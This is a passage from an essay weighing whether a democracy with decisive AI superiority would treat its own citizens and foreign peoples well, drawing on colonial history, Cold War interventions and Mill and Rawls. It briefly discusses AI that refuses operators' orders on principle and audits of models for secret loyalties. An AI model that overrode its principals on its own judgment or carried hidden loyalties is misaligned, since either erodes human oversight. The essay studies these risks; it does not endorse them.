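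Arendt's claim fits the facts badly as a general law. Britain had the largest empire in history and steadily extended the vote at home while it ruled India. Germany had a much smaller empire, lost it in 1919, and produced the Nazis. France fits the claim better. In May 1958, army officers in Algeria, afraid that Paris would give up the colony, joined a revolt against the government, seized Corsica and threatened to land paratroopers in the capital. The Fourth Republic collapsed, and Charles de Gaulle took power. Democracy survived, partly because of de Gaulle and partly because the army relied on conscripts, as an army of machines would not. When four generals rebelled against him in 1961, many conscripts in Algeria heard his appeal on their transistor radios and refused to follow their officers, and the revolt failed within days.

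The historian Alfred McCoy traces a more specific route in *Policing America's Empire* (2009). After the United States conquered the Philippines, its officials built a modern surveillance system there, with paid informers and detailed files on leading Filipinos, free from many of the legal limits that applied at home. One of the officers, Ralph Van Deman, later created the army's intelligence service in Washington when the United States entered the First World War. It spied on Americans with the help of about 250,000 civilian volunteers.

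McCoy shows that people and methods came back from the colony. It is harder to show that the colony was necessary for domestic spying, because the war led other governments to spy on their citizens too. The damage was also partly reversible, since American officials cut back domestic spying in the 1920s. But AI would make it much easier to bring surveillance methods home. Van Deman took years to rebuild in Washington what he had learned in Manila, whereas an agency could turn a program for monitoring foreigners on Americans by changing a setting. Something like this has already happened with an American database of foreign intelligence, which also contains messages to and from Americans. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI misused it more than 278,000 times, including to look up protesters and political donors. Amodei's limits forbid mass surveillance only at home, so they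 would leave such a system in place for a future president to misuse.

### Which safeguards exist

The United States has laws against much of what a would-be autocrat would do, but they have gaps. For example, the Posse Comitatus Act restrains the use of the army at home, but the Insurrection Act lets the president set that restraint aside in an emergency that the president declares. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but a defense secretary could change that policy. Although soldiers have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, no American law requires military AI to do the same.

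AI that refuses such orders already partly exists. The principles Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 prohibit it from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic can rewrite these principles and applies them only to its general-purpose models, so a special military version could have different ones. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that a government may not tolerate a supplier whose AI can refuse orders.

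Katzke and Futerman want AI to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Such an AI could refuse orders, much as a reluctant soldier might, but someone has to write the principles and decide hard cases. A company with that role would gain a veto over an elected government, and giving the role to the president would remove the safeguard against presidential abuse. Congress could write the principles and let courts test the models, but this is only an idea at present. The approach also carries a safety risk, because an AI that disobeys bad orders might disobey good ones by mistake.

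Having several developers is currently the most effective safeguard, though nobody planned it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of similar strength, so no single chief executive has exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, that companies audit their models for secret loyalties, and that more people share access to the most capable systems. The Pentagon uses several suppliers, but no law requires this, and nobody requires audits for secret loyalties. Using several suppliers also offers little protection against a president they all obey. A single national project, which some advocates of racing recommend, would remove the protection that having several developers now provides.

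MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centers and chip production across democratic countries. Dividing control this way could greatly lower the risk. Suppose three democracies each had a real veto over the most dangerous uses of AI and a 1% yearly risk of breakdown. If the risks were independent, the chance that all three would fail within 50 years would be about 6%, compared with 39% for one country. The risks aren't fully independent, since democracies often decline in waves, and a veto is useful only if the strongest member can't ignore it. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some power of this kind because American companies need their machines and chips. But American policy is to make more of the chips at home, which would weaken that power.

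### An autocracy starts from a worse position

All these dangers are greater in an autocracy. China's leaders already rule without elections and independent courts, so they don't need a coup to escape them. Even if a democracy has a 39% chance of failing over 50 years, an autocracy lacks these checks from the start. Some autocracies do become democracies, as South Korea did in the late 1980s and Taiwan in the 1990s, but lock-in would prevent such transitions. If either a democracy or an autocracy had to have a decisive advantage, the risk of democratic backsliding would be a reason to demand safeguards, not to prefer the autocracy.

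This risk reduces the value of a democratic victory. Suppose that either a democracy or an autocracy is certain to gain a decisive advantage, and that a winning democracy would have a 39% chance of permanently becoming an autocracy. Raising the democracy's chance of winning by 10 percentage points would then lower the chance of a permanent, dominant autocracy by only about 6 points. Most or all of that gain would disappear if the methods used to achieve it, such as secrecy, haste and a single national project, also raised the democracy's risk of becoming an autocracy from 39% to 50%. For example, if those methods raised its chance of winning from 70% to 80%, the chance of a dominant autocracy would rise from 57% to 60%.

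## How have dominant democracies treated foreign peoples?

A dominant country could remain a democracy and still treat foreigners terribly, as Athens did in 416 BC. Any adult male citizen could vote in the Athenian assembly, though women, slaves and resident foreigners could not. Athens also collected tribute from an empire of smaller cities. That year it sent 38 ships to Melos, a neutral island, and demanded that the islanders join the empire. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys dismiss arguments about justice because "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." The Melians refused to join. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured and sold the women and children as slaves.

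Thucydides composed the dialogue himself, but other Greek writers confirm the massacre. He also describes how the Athenian assembly voted in 427 BC to kill every man in Mytilene, an ally that had rebelled, and narrowly reversed its decision the next day. Diodotus, who spoke for mercy, argued only that a massacre would be bad policy, because future rebels would fight to the death. A ship with the new orders arrived just in time, though Athens still executed about a thousand men. Most Mytileneans survived because open debate let the Athenians reconsider, but the Mytileneans had no vote in the decision.

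### Three empires with voters at home

When Indian soldiers and many civilians rebelled against British rule in 1857, only about a fifth of British men could vote. British troops stormed Delhi, looted it and massacred many of its people, as MacDonald recounts in *Civilized Barbarism* (2023). By 1919 nearly all British men and most women over 30 had the vote. That April, Brigadier General Reginald Dyer ordered his troops to fire without warning on an unarmed crowd in a walled garden in Amritsar. The official count was 379 dead, and the true number was probably higher. An inquiry condemned Dyer, the army removed him, and the House of Commons backed its decision. But the House of Lords voted to support him, newspaper readers raised £26,000 for him, and he never stood trial. By the time of the Bengal famine in 1943, British women had the vote on the same terms as men.

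France was a monarchy when it conquered Algeria, but it kept the colony after becoming a republic. French women voted for the first time on April 29, 1945. Nine days later, a demonstration in the Algerian town of Sétif turned into an uprising that killed about a hundred Europeans, and the army and armed settlers took revenge on Muslim towns. In Guelma alone, according to MacDonald, settler vigilantes executed over a quarter of the adult men. Algerian Muslims had some voting rights, but a 1947 law gave them only half the seats in an Algerian assembly, although they outnumbered Europeans about eight to one. Officials then rigged the first election. During the war of independence from 1954 to 1962, the army routinely tortured prisoners and forced about two million villagers from their homes. Several hundred thousand Algerians died. French voters helped end the war. About three-quarters backed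 self-determination for Algeria in January 1961, and 91% approved the peace agreement in April 1962.

The United States bought the Philippines from Spain for $20 million, in a treaty that the Senate approved in 1899 with one vote to spare. Most American women could not vote at the time, and Southern states were taking the vote away from Black men. Filipinos who had already declared independence fought their new rulers. On the island of Samar, General Jacob Smith ordered his men to kill everyone over the age of ten who could carry a weapon. At least 200,000 civilians died in the war, mostly from disease and hunger. Newspapers reported the abuses, a Senate committee held hearings, and a court-martial convicted Smith, but he got only a reprimand and early retirement.

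American rule later became milder. Filipinos elected an assembly in 1907. Congress promised them independence in 1916, and in 1934 it passed a law setting a date. It did so partly because of pressure from American farmers who competed with Filipino sugar and unions that opposed Filipino immigration.

By modern standards, postwar France was the most democratic of these three rulers, and its war in Algeria was one of the worst. Fearon (2013), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, says that a democracy that conquered territory and treated its people as subjects without political rights would cease to be a democracy. By that standard, Britain, France and the United States were not democracies while they held these colonies, so their conduct would not count against democracy. But a country that used AI to impose its will on foreigners who had no vote would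 not be a democracy either, so this defense gives up the idea of democratic dominance.

### Colonial wars in numbers

MacDonald compiled 193 cases of European states and other great powers fighting colonial wars between 1816 and 2003. Using about 600 sources, he judged whether each state had deliberately targeted civilians, for example by burning villages or destroying crops. States targeted civilians in 76% of the colonial wars, compared with 31% of wars between states. In 12% of the colonial wars, they intentionally killed at least 50,000 civilians within five years, compared with 6% of wars between states. The political scientist Alexander Downes had earlier found that only 29% of colonial powers targeted civilians. MacDonald suspects that his figure is higher because he had a fuller list of wars and more recent histories.

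In MacDonald's main model, a colonial power was 46 percentage points more likely to target civilians of a different race, though this result weakens in some versions of the model. British conduct in southern Africa illustrates the pattern. About 28,000 Boers, white settlers of mostly Dutch descent, died in British camps during the war of 1899 to 1902. When liberal critics in Britain protested, officials tried to improve the camps. In 1906, colonial forces fighting a Zulu rebellion drove starving women and children back into the bush, and nobody objected to their use of expanding bullets. British citizens were free to protest in both cases, but they used that freedom on behalf of the white victims.

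MacDonald includes regime type only as a control variable, but the case list in his appendix, *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, allows a rough comparison. Of the colonial wars that began in 1945 or later, democracies fought 19 and committed mass killings in five. Portugal's dictatorship and the Soviet Union fought four between them and committed mass killings in three. Apartheid South Africa, which is hard to classify, fought one without a mass killing. The rate was much higher for autocracies, but four wars is a very small sample. The difference between France and Britain, both democracies, was even larger. France committed mass killings in four of its seven wars and Britain in none of its eight, though Britain's war in Kenya may have been close to the threshold.

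Other research directly compares democracies with other regimes. Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003), in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, found that democracies' apparent tendency to fight more colonial wars disappears after accounting for other factors. Since 1945, democracies have fought fewer of these wars than other states. Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting Go Without a Fight*, studied decolonization from 1900 to 1994 and found that democratic empires were significantly less likely to go to war with colonies moving toward independence. Institutional limits on the executive seemed to explain this better than elections or mass opinion. If so, a democracy whose president governs mostly by decree may show less of this restraint than one with strong courts and a strong legislature.

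### Coups and elections

During the Cold War, the United States tried to choose other countries' governments far more often than it ruled their people directly. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) uses declassified documents to identify 70 American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them secret. An American-backed government took power in 25 of the secret operations. The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64, and at least six operations aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime. The United States encouraged a move to democracy in about an eighth of the secret operations and three of the six open ones. O'Rourke concludes that American officials backed whoever seemed most likely to share their interests.

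In 1954 a CIA operation drove out Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, and a series of military-dominated governments followed. About 200,000 people died in the civil war that began in 1960. O'Rourke finds that about half of the governments that secret American operations brought to power later lost it violently. Secrecy let American leaders act against the values they professed in public and made their actions harder for American voters to judge, although foreigners often knew. In more than 70% of cases, somebody publicly accused the United States of involvement at the time.

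A country can also interfere in a foreign election without overthrowing anyone. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) identifies 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried to help or hurt one side, at some loss to itself or the other country. They typically used secret campaign money and public threats to cut off aid. The United States carried out 81 of these interventions and the Soviet Union or Russia 36, affecting about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections in that period. Almost two-thirds of the interventions were secret. On average, the interventions raised the favored side's vote share by about three percentage points, enough to change the results of many close elections.

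Washington and Moscow backed opposing sides in only seven of these elections, although American officials have often said they interfered because the other side did. In 43 cases the target country had the highest possible score on a standard scale of democracy, so the interventions did not mainly affect sham democracies. Levin's *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (2025) extends the data to 2014 and contains 37% more cases.

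Levin counts interference only where there was a competitive election, and the Soviet Union prevented such elections in most of Eastern Europe. The count of 81 to 36 therefore does not mean that the United States was twice as hostile to self-government as the Soviet Union. The sources also differ, as much of the Soviet evidence comes from notes that a KGB archivist smuggled to the West, while the American evidence comes from declassified files and congressional investigations. The figures do show that a democracy can respect elections at home and manipulate them abroad. Its citizens may accept this, since surveys described in HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* found that Americans, among others, have no problem with their own government interfering in foreign elections.

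### Civilians in wartime

Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 civilians. Valentino, Huth and Croco studied the same period and found no evidence that regime type explains how much states targeted civilians. Neither result supports the idea that democracies treat foreign civilians more mercifully.

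*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) argues that states target civilians mainly when they are desperate to win a long war and save their own soldiers, or when they want to annex land and remove the people who live there. Voters care about their own soldiers, so the first motive may be especially strong in a democracy. The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. In a Gallup poll that month, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings.

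A later book, Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War*, offers more favorable evidence about democratic dominance. Downes argues that quick victories over much weaker enemies allowed the United States to avoid deliberately targeting civilians in the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Decisive AI superiority would make most victories quick. But well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the years after the quick victory of 2003, many at the hands of insurgents and militias that the occupiers could not control.

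### Occupation, aid and consent

The treatment of West Germany and Japan after World War II is the best evidence in favor of dominant democracies. Germany and Japan had surrendered unconditionally, so their occupiers could have done almost anything to them. In February 1946, American officials in Tokyo took about a week to draft a constitution that made the government answer to an elected parliament and guaranteed women equal rights. The Japanese have never amended it. Land reform turned millions of tenant farmers into landowners. The occupation of Japan ended in 1952, though the United States kept Okinawa until 1972. West Germans were largely governing themselves by 1949. Through the Marshall Plan, the United States gave about $13 billion to Western Europe, including former enemies, between 1948 and 1952.

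Germany allows an unusually direct comparison, because Western democracies occupied one part of the defeated country and the Soviet Union occupied the other. By 1961 about three million people had left East Germany for the West, and the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop more from leaving. Korea complicates the comparison, because the United States occupied the southern half in 1945 and then supported autocrats there for most of the next four decades. South Koreans won democracy in 1987 largely through their own protests.

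Competition with the Soviet Union was an important reason for American generosity. Officials in Washington decided to rebuild German industry instead of restricting it partly because a prosperous Western Europe was less likely to turn communist. The rivalry was not the only reason, since the main reforms in Japan began before the Cold War was fully under way. Still, a country with decisive AI superiority would have no rival to compete with for foreigners' loyalty.

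Some political scientists think many countries willingly accepted American leadership. In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argues that the United States made its power acceptable by tying itself to institutions such as NATO, which gave weaker allies a voice. Democracy made its promises more believable, because foreign governments could follow the debates in Washington and lobby there. David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) describes a bargain in which a dominant country provides order and protection, and others accept its authority over some of their decisions. Lake finds that countries more dependent on the United States spend less on their own defense and join American-led coalitions more often. This fits his account, but countries might also do both because they are afraid to refuse.

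A better test of consent is what happens when a country tries to leave. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, which they did. The US Navy also left the Philippines after the country's Senate rejected a new treaty on American bases in 1991. When Hungary's government announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet alliance, Soviet tanks crushed the country's revolution and about 2,500 Hungarians died. The United States allowed Latin Americans less freedom than it allowed the French. O'Rourke describes a class of American operations in Latin America meant to keep countries politically subordinate.

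Decolonization also counts in democracy's favor. Szostak argues in *Unprecedented Development* that Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands gave up many colonies fairly peacefully because their citizens could question the empire and vote to change policy. Portugal, a dictatorship, fought in three African colonies until its officers overthrew the regime in 1974. But Jansen and Osterhammel (2017) describe in *Decolonization* how European governments hoped to transfer power over decades to leaders they trusted. Nationalist movements and Europe's weakness after 1945 forced them to move faster.

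### Four years with a nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not threaten to attack the Soviet Union unless the Soviets gave up their own nuclear program. People who trust democracies with decisive AI can therefore point to a democracy that had an extraordinary advantage and did not use it to rule the world.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear production, inspect all countries and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working. The Soviet Union blocked the plan. It wanted every country to destroy its bombs first, because under Baruch's terms it would have had to stop its own program and admit inspectors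 while the Americans were still armed. Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. Few dominant powers have proposed handing their main advantage to an international body, but the Baruch Plan would have left the United States ahead during the whole transition.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the ability of any country it didn't trust to make the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued several times between 1945 and 1948 for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. He thought it would probably give in, but if it didn't, he preferred an early war to a much worse one after both sides had the bomb. Aschenbrenner and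 Amodei don't propose such a war, but they share Russell's belief that democracies have a brief chance to settle the matter before their rivals catch up.

The simplest explanation for American restraint is that a threat might have failed. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, with few aircraft able to carry them. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. In May 1949 the Harmon Report, an American military study, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender. The Americans also thought they had more time than they did, since most of their intelligence analysts did not expect a Soviet bomb until the early 1950s.

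Democracy plays a larger part in other explanations. Voters and soldiers' families had demanded rapid demobilization, which cut the armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to under 2 million in 1947. President Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary weapon, because it killed women and children. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that many American leaders considered preventive war immoral. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union both because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably would not make the Soviets give in.

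We cannot tell from a single case whether the moral objections were decisive or were easy to hold because an attack looked unlikely to work. A decisive advantage in AI would remove the practical obstacles, so moral objections alone would have to prevent an attack.

### Autocracies with similar power

The Soviet Union treated Eastern Europe much worse than the United States treated Western Europe. It imposed one-party rule, deported more than 90,000 people from the Baltic countries in a few days in March 1949, and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop peaceful reforms. The economist Paul Marer estimated that it took about $14 billion out of Eastern Europe in the first decade after the war, roughly what the Marshall Plan gave to Western Europe. Yet in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, an autocrat, let the region's communist governments fall without sending in troops, and gave up that empire with far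 less bloodshed than democratic France had caused in Algeria.

Japan's record suggests that a country's treatment of foreign peoples can depend on its type of regime. In April 1919, two days after Dyer's troops fired on the crowd in Amritsar, Japanese soldiers in Korea killed about two dozen villagers, most of them trapped in a burning church. Japan then had an elected parliament and a prime minister from a political party, though only a few percent of the population could vote. It made some concessions in Korea afterwards. The military gained control of the government in the 1930s. After taking Nanjing in 1937, Japanese soldiers killed at least tens of thousands of prisoners and civilians, and many historians think the number was closer to 200,000. But by then Japan was also fighting a vast war of conquest, and Downes would expect any state to be more brutal in that kind of war.

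China's army entered Tibet in 1950. An agreement signed under military pressure the next year promised Tibet autonomy, but China crushed an uprising in 1959 and destroyed most of Tibet's monasteries over the next two decades. Estimates of the death toll vary enormously. China considers Tibet part of its own territory, and MacDonald's data exclude Tibet because they cover only European states and other great powers. Elsewhere, China fought in Korea, attacked India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. It has not fought a major war since, while the United States has invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq.

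China's restraint since 1979 may reflect its leaders' priorities, or it may reflect their inability to fight far from home. Until recently China had no aircraft carriers or overseas bases. It has used trade to punish other countries where it could, as when it restricted imports of Norwegian salmon after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to a Chinese dissident. China's foreign record is therefore a poor guide to what it would do with overwhelming power, and its conduct in Tibet may be a better one because nobody there could stop it.

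### Regime, power and opportunity

Whether a country dominates others depends largely on its power. Norway has never overthrown a government in Latin America, but it has also never had the power to do so. The United States treated West Germany generously and Guatemala brutally in the same decade, under much the same constitution, so regime type cannot explain that difference. Guatemala was weak, had no ally that could protect it, and had a president whom American officials considered sympathetic to communism.

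Regime type has a clearer effect on how long abuses last and whether they come to light. The Congo is an unusually good comparison because King Leopold II had to answer to a parliament in Belgium but ruled the colony as his personal property from 1885. His agents took hostages and mutilated villagers to make them collect rubber, and millions of people probably died from violence, hunger and disease. After campaigners in Britain and elsewhere exposed the system, Belgium's parliament took over the colony in 1908. Forced labor continued, but the worst terror subsided. The Congolese still had no vote, but they benefited because Belgian politicians had to care about their own reputations.

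This kind of pressure works only if cruelty harms a government at home. *Military capacity and state perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* studied 60 governments and 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. Stronger armed forces killed more civilians in autocracies and among ethnic groups other than the government's own, where killing did the government little political harm. The research covers conflicts within countries, so applying it to foreigners is a guess. But foreigners usually have even less political influence than a country's own minorities, and AI would greatly increase military strength.

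The evidence leaves room for disagreement because there have been few dominant democracies, and the standards for calling a country democratic have changed. Athens kept slaves, Britain excluded most men from voting in 1857, and the United States kept most Black Southerners from voting until the 1960s. A critic can say that these countries were democratic enough to count, while a defender can attribute the worst cases to a lack of democracy. The record of democracies since 1945 looks better, especially in how they treated their allies and gave up most of their colonies. But Algeria, Guatemala and Levin's election data still count against them, and rivalry with the Soviet Union may explain some of the improvement.

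Democratic empires ended partly because subject peoples made them hard to maintain. Filipinos, Indians and Algerians could strike, boycott, refuse to cooperate or fight, and voters in the ruling country eventually tired of the burden. No past power had AI that could do the work of its soldiers, police and officials. With enough obedient machines, a dominant democracy could rule a people without their cooperation and without sending many of its own citizens. Goldsmith and He found that colonies were more likely to fight when they were closer in power to their rulers. A people with no chance of winning may not fight, and their rulers may then look peaceful without having become any kinder.

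## Can ruling other peoples for their own good be justified?

Defenders of the European and American empires often said that conquest was good for the conquered. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave this claim its most careful liberal form in *On Liberty* (1859). The book mainly argues that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, never for their own good, but Mill made an exception for peoples he called barbarians. Few AI proponents would use that word, but some want democracies to use superior AI to change other peoples' governments, partly for those peoples' benefit.

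### Mill's exception

Mill's rule does not protect children, because they still need others to look after them. He excluded "backward states of society" for the same reason. In his view, a despot may rule such a society if he aims to improve it and succeeds. Once its people can improve through persuasion and free discussion, a ruler may coerce them only for the security of others. Mill thought that every nation his readers needed to consider had reached that point long ago.

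Two years later, in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, Mill applied this idea to the British Empire. He argued that Canadians and Australians, whom he considered as civilized as the British, should run their own internal affairs and be free to leave the empire. He thought India was not ready for representative government and needed a good despot. Native dynasties produced one only rarely and by accident, he believed, but a more civilized country ought to be able to supply one after another. He therefore considered British rule legitimate only if it was competent, benefited Indians, and prepared them to do without it. He called rulers who did not even aim at this "selfish usurpers."

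These are demanding conditions, but Mill left the ruler to judge whether it had met them. He gave no test for when a people becomes capable of free discussion, and a ruler who benefits from an empire has a reason to keep finding its subjects unready. The Indian National Congress first met in 1885 to debate resolutions and petition the government, which looks very much like free discussion, but India did not become independent until 1947.

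### Mill's doubts about foreign rulers

Mill had a personal stake in the question, having worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India until the British government took over in 1858. Yet he gave some of the best arguments against foreign rule. He argued that foreigners have to learn slowly what a local person knows by instinct. They rely on informants without knowing whom to trust, and tend to trust whoever is most submissive. British settlers in India had friends in Parliament and the press, so their complaints got a hearing. Even when the British public sympathized with Indians, it mostly heard from landlords and deposed princes, while the "silent myriads" had nobody to speak for them.

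Mill considered a government despotic if it answered to a people other than the one it ruled. He was not sure that a despotism of twenty million voters was any better than a despotism of one man. He wanted experts to govern India, with elected ministers able only to inspect their work and veto their decisions. He thought Parliament was useful mainly because it made the experts defend themselves in public.

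If Mill is right, foreign rule improves when voters in the ruling country have less control over it. That weakens the case for democratic dominance, because the ruling country's democracy then does little for the people it rules, and an autocracy with equally good officials might do just as well. Mill may also have been biased, since the expert body he recommended closely resembled his former employer.

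Even publicity was a weak restraint. After colonial forces killed more than 400 people while suppressing a rebellion in Jamaica in 1865, Mill led a committee that tried to prosecute the governor, Edward Eyre. English magistrates and a grand jury refused to send Eyre for trial.

Powerful AI could overcome some of Mill's practical objections. An AI administrator could speak every Indian language and pay constant attention to every village, but it would still answer to foreigners. Elsewhere in the same book, Mill thought that even an all-seeing despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything well would make the people passive, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs. An AI that governed a country perfectly could therefore defeat the purpose of tutelage, which is to prepare people to govern themselves.

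### Tocqueville and national greatness

Mill's friend Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote *Democracy in America*, defended the French conquest of Algeria more for France's sake than for the Algerians'. In an 1841 essay he wrote that leaving would show the world that France was in decline. He accepted burning crops and seizing unarmed men, women and children as regrettable necessities of the war. In 1847 he told the French parliament that France had made Muslim society more miserable, ignorant and barbarous than before. By Mill's standard, French rule would then have been unjustified, but Tocqueville wanted France to keep Algeria and govern it better. Mill disliked this kind of patriotism and wrote to him in 1842 that the French needed a better idea of national glory.

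Arguments for democratic leadership in AI often combine concern for foreigners with concern for national power. Anthropic, for example, cites both the danger of repression and the balance of power among nations. Both reasons favor staying ahead of China, but they conflict when a friendly autocrat wants to buy AI to monitor his own people. A government that cared mainly about its own power would sell it to him despite the danger of repression.

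### Did liberalism produce the exception?

Some earlier thinkers rejected the idea that Europeans had weaker duties to distant peoples. The British politician Edmund Burke argued that all political power is a trust, and that those who hold it must answer for how they use it. He spent years prosecuting Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, for corruption and cruelty. He mocked the "geographical morality" by which an act could be a crime in London but acceptable in India. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. Burke still wanted Britain to keep governing India, but to do so justly.

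Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) forbids states to interfere by force in another state's constitution, and allows foreigners to visit a country but not to settle there without its people's agreement. In 1797 Kant rejected the argument that conquest was justified because it civilized people, on the grounds that good intentions could not remove the injustice of the means. He had ranked human races in his earlier work, and scholars disagree about how fully he changed his mind.

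The political theorist Uday Singh Mehta argues in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999) that the exception came from liberalism itself. Liberals said that all human beings were capable of reason, but they recognized reason most easily in people who lived as they did. They saw unfamiliar ways of life as a kind of childhood, which they wanted to help people outgrow. Jennifer Pitts disagrees in *A Turn to Empire* (2005). She points out that Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham, as well as Burke, criticized European empires. Liberals became more favorable to empire in the nineteenth century, when many of them adopted theories of progress that ranked all societies on one scale.

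Pitts's examples make it hard to believe that liberal principles must lead to empire. Mill's argument also supports her, because his rule against coercing people for their own good would have protected Indians if he had not ranked societies.

Amodei comes close to a theory of progress when he compares autocracy with feudalism, which he says the industrial revolution made unworkable. He suggests that autocracy may no longer be acceptable to people once AI is powerful. But he considers only the government out of date. He says he admires the Chinese people and supports their dissidents, and nothing in his essay implies that they need a teacher. Mill's exception would not apply to them anyway. Chinese people can plainly improve their lives through discussion, which is one reason their government censors it, so by Mill's rule nobody may coerce them for their own good.

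### Why rule that helps people can still wrong them

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), the philosopher Lea Ypi argues that foreign rule is wrong if it forces people into a political relationship without an equal say in its terms. It would be wrong even if it involved no stolen land, made people richer and healthier, and was less harsh than the government it replaced. Her argument suggests that a union on fair and equal terms could in principle correct this wrong.

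Anna Stilz argues in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) that people have an interest in belonging to political institutions they can accept as their own, so an equal say isn't always enough. If France had given every Algerian an equal vote in French elections, Algerians who did not want to be part of France would still have had a complaint.

Both arguments apply to a democratic bloc that cured a poor country's diseases but also chose its laws. Neither argument justifies a native dictator's rule, because he denies his citizens an equal say and many of them may regard his institutions as alien too. Ypi and Stilz explain what is wrong with ruling another people for its own good, but deciding what outsiders may do about a native dictator requires a further argument.

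### Which governments must a democracy tolerate?

The American philosopher John Rawls took a middle position in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought liberal peoples must treat some non-liberal peoples, which he called "decent", as equals. He invented an example, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office and the rulers do not face competitive elections. But its government respects basic human rights, tolerates other religions, consults every group, answers objections seriously and does not attack its neighbors.

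Rawls distinguished such peoples from outlaw states, which wage aggressive wars or violate basic human rights. Liberal peoples may pressure outlaw states and, in grave cases, intervene by force. They should also help societies that are too poor or disorganized to be decent, but only until those societies can manage their own affairs.

Rawls's rules conflict with the original entente strategy, which offers AI benefits in return for help in promoting democracy. Rawls thought it unreasonable for a liberal government to pay other peoples to become more liberal, though private citizens could raise money for the purpose. One-party rule alone would not make China an outlaw state. Its mass detention of Uyghurs is much stronger evidence that it is one, and on Rawls's view could justify sanctions against China, but not a policy against all autocracies.

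Critics such as Kok-Chor Tan object that Rawls respects peoples at the expense of the dissenters among them. AI makes this objection stronger. The rulers of Kazanistan may consult their subjects partly because they need their cooperation, and obedient machines could end that need. A decent society might then become an outlaw state whose government nobody inside the country could remove. But a democracy with the same machines could also become a tyranny, so if the danger alone justified intervention, it would also justify other countries intervening in the United States.

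### Defense, rescue and tutelage

A democracy that interferes abroad may be defending itself or an ally, rescuing people who want help, or deciding for other people what is good for them. Defense requires a real threat and should end when the threat ends. It doesn't require the consent of people in the threatening country, but it gives no right to redesign their society. Rescue requires the consent of the people being rescued. Deciding what is good for people without their consent depends on Mill's discredited claim that some peoples cannot judge for themselves.

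Refusing to sell surveillance equipment to a dictator is the easiest case to justify. Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), condemned helping any government to keep down its own people, so refusing to help hardly needs justification. A ban on selling any advanced chips to China needs more, because it also deprives Chinese hospitals and students of computing power. Defending Taiwan may justify the ban if the chips would otherwise support an attack on the island.

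Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." This could mean defense, such as disabling missiles before an attack; rescue, such as helping Uyghurs avoid police surveillance at their request; or tutelage, such as choosing China's next leaders. Amodei does not say which operations he has in mind or when they would end. They would normally be secret, so most of the people affected could neither agree nor object, and secret American operations during the Cold War set a poor precedent.

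Mill did allow something similar in self-defense. He thought that if a coalition of despots threatened England because it was free, England should regard the popular party in every country on the Continent as its natural ally. This could justify helping Chinese dissidents if China threatened to attack a democracy. But China's government could use the same reasoning if it felt threatened by the United States. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of Amodei's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz says the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Allowing countries to undermine any hostile government from within would therefore protect nobody. Amodei needs to show that the threat comes mainly from one side, or defend only operations that stop particular attacks.

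The information war is easier to justify. In 2024 Amodei proposed giving people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments could not block or monitor, and thought that propaganda would probably be unnecessary. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a sympathetic reading, Corr (2025) expects Chinese citizens to use this information to build their own movement for democracy. People could ignore the services or use them to criticize the United States, so the services would give them more choices without deciding for them.

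It would be different if the AI secretly worked to change its users' loyalties. People might then demand democracy because a foreign intelligence service had persuaded them to, and their demand would be poor evidence that they had consented to its help. Corr also suggests that democracies could offer the benefits of AI in exchange for democratic reforms. That would at least be open, but democracies would be bargaining with the rulers, and ordinary people would go without medicines if those rulers refused.

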